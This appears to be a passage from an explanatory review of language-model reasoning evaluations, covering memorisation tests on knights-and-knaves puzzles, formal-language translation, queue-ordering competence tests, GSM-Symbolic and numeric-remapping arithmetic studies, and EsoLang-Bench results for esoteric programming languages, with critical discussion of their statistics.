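Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used these puzzles to measure how much a model relies on memory. Their program generates puzzles with two to eight people and makes six altered versions of each. Two versions change the answer by replacing a statement or part of one. The other four change only the language, for example by using unusual names or reversing the roles so that knights always lie.

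Their memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in the original version but not after alteration:

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency}) = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{solved in both versions}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those after alteration, its consistency is 60% and its score is 36%.

A model that makes random mistakes also gets a score above zero. If it solves each version of a puzzle independently with probability p, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. After Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models on eight-person puzzles, the score on the training puzzles was about 50%, which is too high for random mistakes to explain if the altered puzzles are about as difficult as the originals.

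Before fine-tuning, the puzzles were hard for most of the 17 models tested. Excluding OpenAI's o1, the best scores were 70% on two-person puzzles and 11% on eight-person puzzles, compared with 25% and 0.4% for guessing. But o1 solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles, so even in 2024 a model that reasoned at length could solve most of them.

Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. Some training data included worked reasoning, and some gave only the answers. GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all of its training puzzles, but both models often failed on altered ones. Both still improved on new puzzles, including puzzles with more or fewer people than those in training.

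The most convincing result came from training GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning. Its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from almost zero to 52%. Guessing would almost never succeed. There are also about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so the model can't have been trained on more than a tiny fraction of them.

Memorisation and generalisation can increase together because they apply to different puzzles. These invented figures show how:

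| Out of 100 training puzzles | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 40 | 95 |
| Still solved after alteration | 20 | 60 |
| Memorisation score | 20% | 35% |
| Share of solved puzzles lost after alteration | 50% | 37% |

The memorisation score rises because the model now solves more puzzles in their original form but not their altered form. It also solves three times as many in both forms. Xie and colleagues observed this pattern in Llama 3. Its memorisation score rose during training, while the share of solved puzzles that it failed after alteration fell.

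Xie and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers, so the models couldn't succeed by repeating the training data. In each answer, they reversed the roles of a random number of people, from one to all of them. Llama 3 still improved. They suggest that it learned from the roles that remained correct, but in five-person puzzles an average of three roles were wrong. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the answer format instead. GPT-4o-mini improved when no more than half of the answers to five-person puzzles were wrong, but not when all of them were.

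The memorisation score also counts some failures that have little to do with memory. When the puzzles were changed so that knights lie, the models' accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama 3's memorisation score was about 80%. Xie and colleagues think the models kept assuming that knights are truthful. A model that assumes this would make the same mistake on a puzzle it had never seen.

### Translating a problem into formal language

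A model can fail a puzzle by misreading the statements or by reasoning badly from them. Having the model only translate the puzzle into formal language, while a program does the deduction, helps separate these causes. For the first two-speaker puzzle, the model would write that A equals "not B" and that B equals "A and B". Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying logical formulas, would then find that A is true and B is false.

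*Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary text with three formal languages on 66 tasks. The languages were Python, Z3's own notation and CSP, which lists variables, their possible values and the constraints on them. The models were GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and they could correct code that failed to run.

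Most models did best in ordinary text and worst in CSP, but QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did well in all four formats. The gap between formats grew on difficult tasks, including some from BBEH. These results are weak evidence of the models' logical ability, since a model that has the right idea but writes broken code still fails.

The best format also depended on the task. GPT-4o did best with Z3 on LogicBench, with CSP on AR-LSAT and with ordinary text on LogiQA. The LogiQA result is consistent with the view that the benchmark needs common sense as well as logic, because a solver can use only the facts that the model writes down.

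Training on one formal language didn't necessarily help with the others. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written in CSP. Its CSP score rose by 28.1 points, but its Python score fell by 15.8 and its Z3 score by 8.9. The model had learned to use CSP notation more than a way of reasoning that works in all three languages.

### Competence-based evaluation

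Jiang and Zhai set a stricter standard, calling a model competent at a kind of problem only if it answers correctly at every size and in every equivalent wording. A test can disprove such competence but never establish it, because there is always a larger problem to try.

They chose a very simple rule. A prompt describes a queue by comparing neighbours, in random order, and asks about the people at the two ends:

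> Bob is in front of Cara. Amy is in front of Bob. Cara is in front of Dan. Is Amy in front of Dan?

The answer is yes. A second version shuffles the sentences again and reverses some of them, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". The queues have 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of prompts at each of nine lengths.

Let R be the share of pairs where the model gets both versions right, D the share where it gets both wrong, and U the share where it gets exactly one right. Then

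$$R + D + U = 1, \qquad \text{mean accuracy} = R + \frac{U}{2}$$

On puzzles with 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 had a mean accuracy of 73.1%, but it solved both versions in only 56.8% of pairs (R) and just one version in 32.7%. Reshuffling alone changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Reversing every sentence as well lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5, so the wording mattered much more than the order.

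Accuracy also depended on vocabulary. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9% across all lengths. It answered "yes" 78% of the time, although only half of the correct answers were "yes". With invented direction words, every model's accuracy on reworded prompts was close to chance, even though the prompt explained how the words related to each other.

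These models had to answer with little or no reasoning, and GPT-5.4's results show how much that limit affects performance. The table covers all lengths up to 1,024.

| Reasoning effort | Original wording | Reworded | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

At high effort, GPT-5.4 gave different answers to only about 11 of 1,800 pairs. It still fails the strict definition of competence, but this task is not hard for a current model that has time to reason. When the queue had 2,048 people, its accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the reworded version. That test also used a different mix of reversed sentences, so the longer queue may not be the only cause.

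Jiang and Zhai tried a second kind of problem, with if–then rules about invented words. When the problems had 32 rules, all eight models scored within four points of chance on the original wording. These models also answered without extended reasoning, so the result doesn't show that such problems are hard for a reasoning model.

The queue task also has a shortcut. Each person at an end appears in only one comparison, so if the only sentence about Amy is "Amy is in front of Bob", she must be first. A model can answer by finding that sentence, without reconstructing the queue. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that mistakes on long queues may therefore be failures to find the sentence in a long prompt.

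They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on correct answers about relations other than "in front of", such as seniority and arrival time. The model reached 100% on those relations, but its accuracy on "in front of" rose only from 55.6% to 56.4%. Reinforcement learning with a different set of relations raised accuracy on "in front of" to 81.2%. The two methods used different data and amounts of training, so the results aren't a fair comparison between them. The experiment does show that a model that learns to solve new problems in familiar words, as Xie's models did with knights and knaves, may still fail when the words change.

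### Ambiguous wording and missing human baselines

A program can guarantee that two versions of a problem have the same answer, but not that they are equally clear. *RobustLR* (2022) replaced rules with logically equivalent ones and found that the models of the time were not robust to the change. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) used deliberately obscure equivalents on four tasks and found that performance fell consistently, which it attributes to models relying on surface patterns instead of understanding.

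That conclusion needs a comparison with people. "If the museum is open, the flag is up" is logically equivalent to "It is not the case that the museum is open and the flag is down". Many readers would take longer over the second sentence and make more mistakes with it, so people's accuracy may also drop, though by less than the models', as it did on GLUE-X.

Using a language model to write the problems can introduce ambiguity too. In one LogicBench example meant to present conflicting evidence, John says that a car is in the driveway, and Sara "counters" that it is not in the garage. The two statements agree, since a car in the driveway isn't in the garage. The example therefore doesn't test whether a model can decide which witness to believe.

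The human averages in the 2023 study of ChatGPT and GPT-4 provide a useful standard for ordinary exam questions. There are no such averages for the "none of the others" versions of ReClor or the queue puzzles, and human results would also depend on the conditions. Given 1,023 shuffled sentences, a person with only a few seconds would have to guess, but could get nearly every answer right with an hour and a pencil. Reasoning effort made a similar difference to GPT-5.4, so a fair comparison would have to limit both the person's time and the model's reasoning effort.

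## Arithmetic with changed numbers and programming in obscure languages

Changing the numbers in a school word problem changes the answer but not the method, so a model that has only memorised the original answer should fail, as with the altered logic puzzles. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test 25 models in *GSM-Symbolic*. They suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. The claim drew a lot of attention, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first looked.

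### One template, two problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 test problems from GSM8K, which need only the four basic operations of arithmetic. They replaced the names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. One template, in shortened form, is:

> [Name] has x building blocks, y stuffed animals and z stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total number of toys to t. How many balls are in the tube?

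The answer is always t − x − y − z. The second row below is one possible draw from the template's ranges.

| Version | x | y | z | t | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Redrawn | 72 | 45 | 83 | 320 | 120 |

Each template has 50 versions, giving 50 test sets of 100 problems each. Harder versions add one or two conditions, such as a discount on phone bills above $10. A further set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Every prompt contained eight solved examples with a chain of thought.

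| Model | Original 100 | Redrawn | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, although all the sets required the same methods. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart.

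### Chance and larger numbers

Chance alone would produce a spread of about that size. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, the same calculation as for ChatGPT's SST-2 score gives a standard deviation of 3.6 points on 100 problems. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 16 points apart. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes this argument and adds that the spread must grow as accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%, because chance variation is largest at 50%. The wider spread on harder problems is therefore not evidence of pattern matching.

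Mirzadeh and colleagues reply, reasonably, that someone who understands a problem gets every version right, not just 85% of them. All 50 sets use the same 100 templates, so a model that always solved some templates and always failed the others would have the same score on every set. The spread in scores shows that success often depended on the names and numbers used. It doesn't show why, since mistakes in addition and reliance on memorised patterns could both make scores vary in this way.

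The fall in average accuracy is also uncertain, because the score on the originals rests on only 100 problems. The ICLR Blogposts analysis found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three scored lower on the redrawn problems and one scored higher. In the results table, two versions of Llama 3 8B have identical scores on the redrawn problems, down to the standard deviation, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. The same is true of two versions of Gemma 7B. A row was probably copied by mistake in each case, which makes two of the four significant differences doubtful, because each pair includes a model with one. The analysis did find some evidence of a general fall across seven largely unrelated models (p = 0.047).

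Larger numbers could explain part of this fall. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so the template can't produce the original problem, whose total is 62 and answer is 14. The same analysis used a separate addition test to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall fall of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B the gap was only 0.8 points, and other templates may have ranges that better match the original problems.

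Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the versions with changed numbers. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 8. Arithmetic errors therefore probably explain some of the drop but not most of it.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and allowed for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models had a significant change in accuracy. They also measured how heavy the numbers in each problem were, by adding up the logarithms of all the whole numbers written in digits:

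$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

This gives 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.9 for the redrawn one. The redrawn problems had larger numbers overall, and when Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. The size of the numbers had no significant effect when the models wrote a Python function and left the calculation to a computer.

New wording in the solved examples also affected the results. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant under any of four alternative prompts. Długosz and colleagues found just two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, whose results they could explain only by learned patterns.

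With 100 original problems, a test would usually miss a true fall of five points, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no fall. The results on the redrawn problems are therefore consistent with some memorisation, but they don't support a general claim that language models can't reason.

### Clauses that read like hints

The drops in accuracy on GSM-NoOp are far too large to be due to chance, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis confirms them for all 25 models. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

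School problems rarely include numbers that don't matter, so a solver may reasonably assume that the small kiwis affect the answer. In another item, the solver must work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The "if" makes the donation sound like part of the calculation. Models that left out the donated food were marked wrong, but many people might do the same.

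Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In one problem, the model must work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that they were 10% cheaper last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to help the models by putting eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, all without the extra clause. Most of the models they tested this way hardly improved, which the researchers take as a sign of a deeper weakness in reasoning. The examples may also have made the problem harder, because a clause that first appears in the ninth version stands out and looks important.

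A rerun in March 2026 supports the idea that many clauses read like hints. It used newly written clauses, since the original ones are not public, and tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores on the full set fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be clearly irrelevant, and on those the three models lost no more than about two points, whereas GPT-4o had lost 32 points in the original study. 117 problems may be too few to detect a fall of a few points, and the filter may have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore. Still, the result makes ambiguity a likely cause of much of the original fall.

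### Remapping numbers automatically

Writing templates by hand takes time, and hand-picked ranges can make the numbers harder. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the process in June 2026 and aimed for small numbers. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a formula for the problem, and a program checks that it gives the original answer.
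2. The model lists which numbers may change and within what limits, for example that a number of people must be whole and positive.
3. The model proposes new numbers, and the program puts them into the formula to get the new answer.
4. The model lists the exact phrases to replace. The program replaces them and checks that no old values remain.

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so the total is 48 + 48/2 = 72. The new version has 30 friends and "a fifth as many", so the total is 30 + 30/5 = 36. If the system had replaced "half as many" with "five", the problem would have needed a different formula, 30 + 5.

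Barker and colleagues started from problems that GPT-OSS 120B had answered correctly. The checks left 732 of 1,885 problems from GSM8K and 1,597 of 1,700 from MAWPS, a collection of shorter and more regular word problems.

| Model | GSM8K, all originals | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, all originals | MAWPS, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
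| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% |

Barker and colleagues report that accuracy on altered GSM8K problems fell by 12 points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma 4. They measure all three falls from 100%, but only GPT-OSS had answered all of the original versions correctly, so the falls for the other two must be smaller than reported.

Comparing the columns of the table has the opposite problem. All three models scored higher on MAWPS after the numbers changed, because the remaining problems were easier than average. If the same is true of GSM8K, Gemma 4's real drop is between 7 and 26 points. Barker and colleagues could have measured the drop by reporting each model's score on the original versions of the 732 problems.

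Even the 12-point fall for GPT-OSS may be partly luck. The model answered each original problem correctly once, but it might have made some errors on a second run with the same text. Some failures may also be unrelated to arithmetic. GPT-4o scored 95% on GSM8K in 2024, so 81% is surprisingly low for Gemma 4, and Barker and colleagues acknowledge that their program may have cut off long replies or failed to read the answers. Models from 2026 may still be sensitive to the numbers in longer word problems, but this study doesn't reliably measure the size of the effect.

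### Programs in obscure languages

A programming test can keep a problem the same but require the solution in a different language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) does this with five *esoteric* languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles and almost nobody uses for real work. The benchmark, first released in March 2026, has 80 problems that range from adding two numbers to classical algorithms. A solution counts only if it passes all six of the problem's tests.

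In Python, adding two and three takes the expression `2 + 3`. In Brainfuck, which has eight one-character commands and a row of memory cells that all start at zero, it takes this:

`++>+++<[->+<]`

- `++` sets the first cell to 2.
- `>+++<` moves right, sets the second cell to 3 and moves back.
- `[->+<]` repeats until the first cell is zero. Each round takes 1 from the first cell and adds 1 to the second.

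The second cell now holds 5. To print it, the program has to move to that cell, add 48 and then print, because Brainfuck prints the character whose code is in the cell, and the code for "5" is 53.

For each language, the table shows how many projects on the code-sharing site GitHub carry its tag, and the best score that any of five models achieved with any of five prompting methods. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

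| Language | What a program looks like | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, read in any direction | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The dialogue of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

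Every problem that a model solved in an esoteric language was among the 20 easiest. Models failed on all the harder problems even though every prompt included documentation for the language. Solved examples hardly helped, as 26 of 2,000 attempts across all models and languages succeeded without examples and 31 with three examples. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, models did best when they could run their program, see the errors and try again, up to five times.

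The type of error varied by language. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's programs broke the rules of the language and never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs were valid code, and the most common error was that they did the wrong thing.

### Scarce training text or hard languages

The abstract of an earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench* said that high scores on ordinary coding tests increasingly reflect memorisation. The later version makes the narrower claim that models struggle to transfer their problem-solving to unfamiliar languages. Memorisation may still widen the gap between scores in familiar and unfamiliar languages, because many of the problems are textbook exercises, such as factorials and the Caesar cipher, with widely published Python solutions.

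The main objection to either claim is that these languages are hard as well as rare. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge this and describe the syntax as deliberately exotic. A Python programmer with only the documentation and no way to run code would probably fail most of these problems too, but the study has no human scores.

Scores in the table don't consistently fall as languages get rarer, as they should if rarity were the main cause. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98 and 11 times as many as Shakespeare, yet no model solved any problems in it. Among the five esoteric languages, the rank correlation between number of projects and best score is only 0.1. Five languages are too few to rule out an effect of rarity, but the design of each language clearly matters a great deal.

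*In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested four other languages, including Pyth, a very compact relative of Python. Sharma and Chopra cite its finding that examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. Models seem to learn an unfamiliar language from examples more easily when they can reuse what they know about a familiar one.

### The same problems with tools

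Giving models tools made only a modest difference at first. According to the EsoLang-Bench website, coding agents that could run their code in an interpreter were about twice as accurate as models with prompts alone. OpenAI's Codex reached 13.8% in Brainfuck.

A follow-up in June 2026 had very different results. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six agents on four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda. The agents could edit files and run programs on their own machine before submitting a solution. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) gives the share of problems that each agent solved:

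| Agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning effort | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 had also taken the original test at the same reasoning effort. With five attempts and error messages, it had solved 16 (5%) of the 320 problems in these four languages. With a full set of tools, it solved all but one, so its score of zero in Whitespace didn't mean it couldn't work in the language.

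The agents did this by *metaprogramming*, the term in the follow-up's title, which means writing a program that writes another program. An agent could write a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code instead of writing the Brainfuck by hand. This moves much of the work back into a familiar language, so a high score is weaker evidence of fluency in Brainfuck than it appears. But the agent still has to understand Brainfuck well enough to generate correct code, and finding this approach is a useful form of adaptation. The weaker agents had the same kinds of tools and solved far fewer problems, so tools alone don't explain the high scores.

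### Changing the values or the medium

GSM-Symbolic and the remapping study keep the solution method and change the values. If the new values are as easy as the old ones, a fall in accuracy suggests that the model depended on the original numbers. Testers can roughly match the difficulty by choosing new values with as many digits as the old ones, and can measure chance variation by running the original problems several times.

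EsoLang-Bench keeps the problem and changes the medium. All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can, so every problem remains solvable. But it doesn't remain equally hard, because one line of Python may become hundreds of commands in Brainfuck. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, a tester would need two more kinds of language:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
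| Convenient | Python | Python with invented keywords |
| Awkward | Python limited to loops and adding or subtracting 1 | Brainfuck |

Comparing the two cells in a row would show the effect of unfamiliarity, and comparing the two in a column would show the effect of difficulty. EsoLang-Bench only compares Python with languages like Brainfuck, which are in the opposite corner of the table, so its 89-point gap combines both effects.
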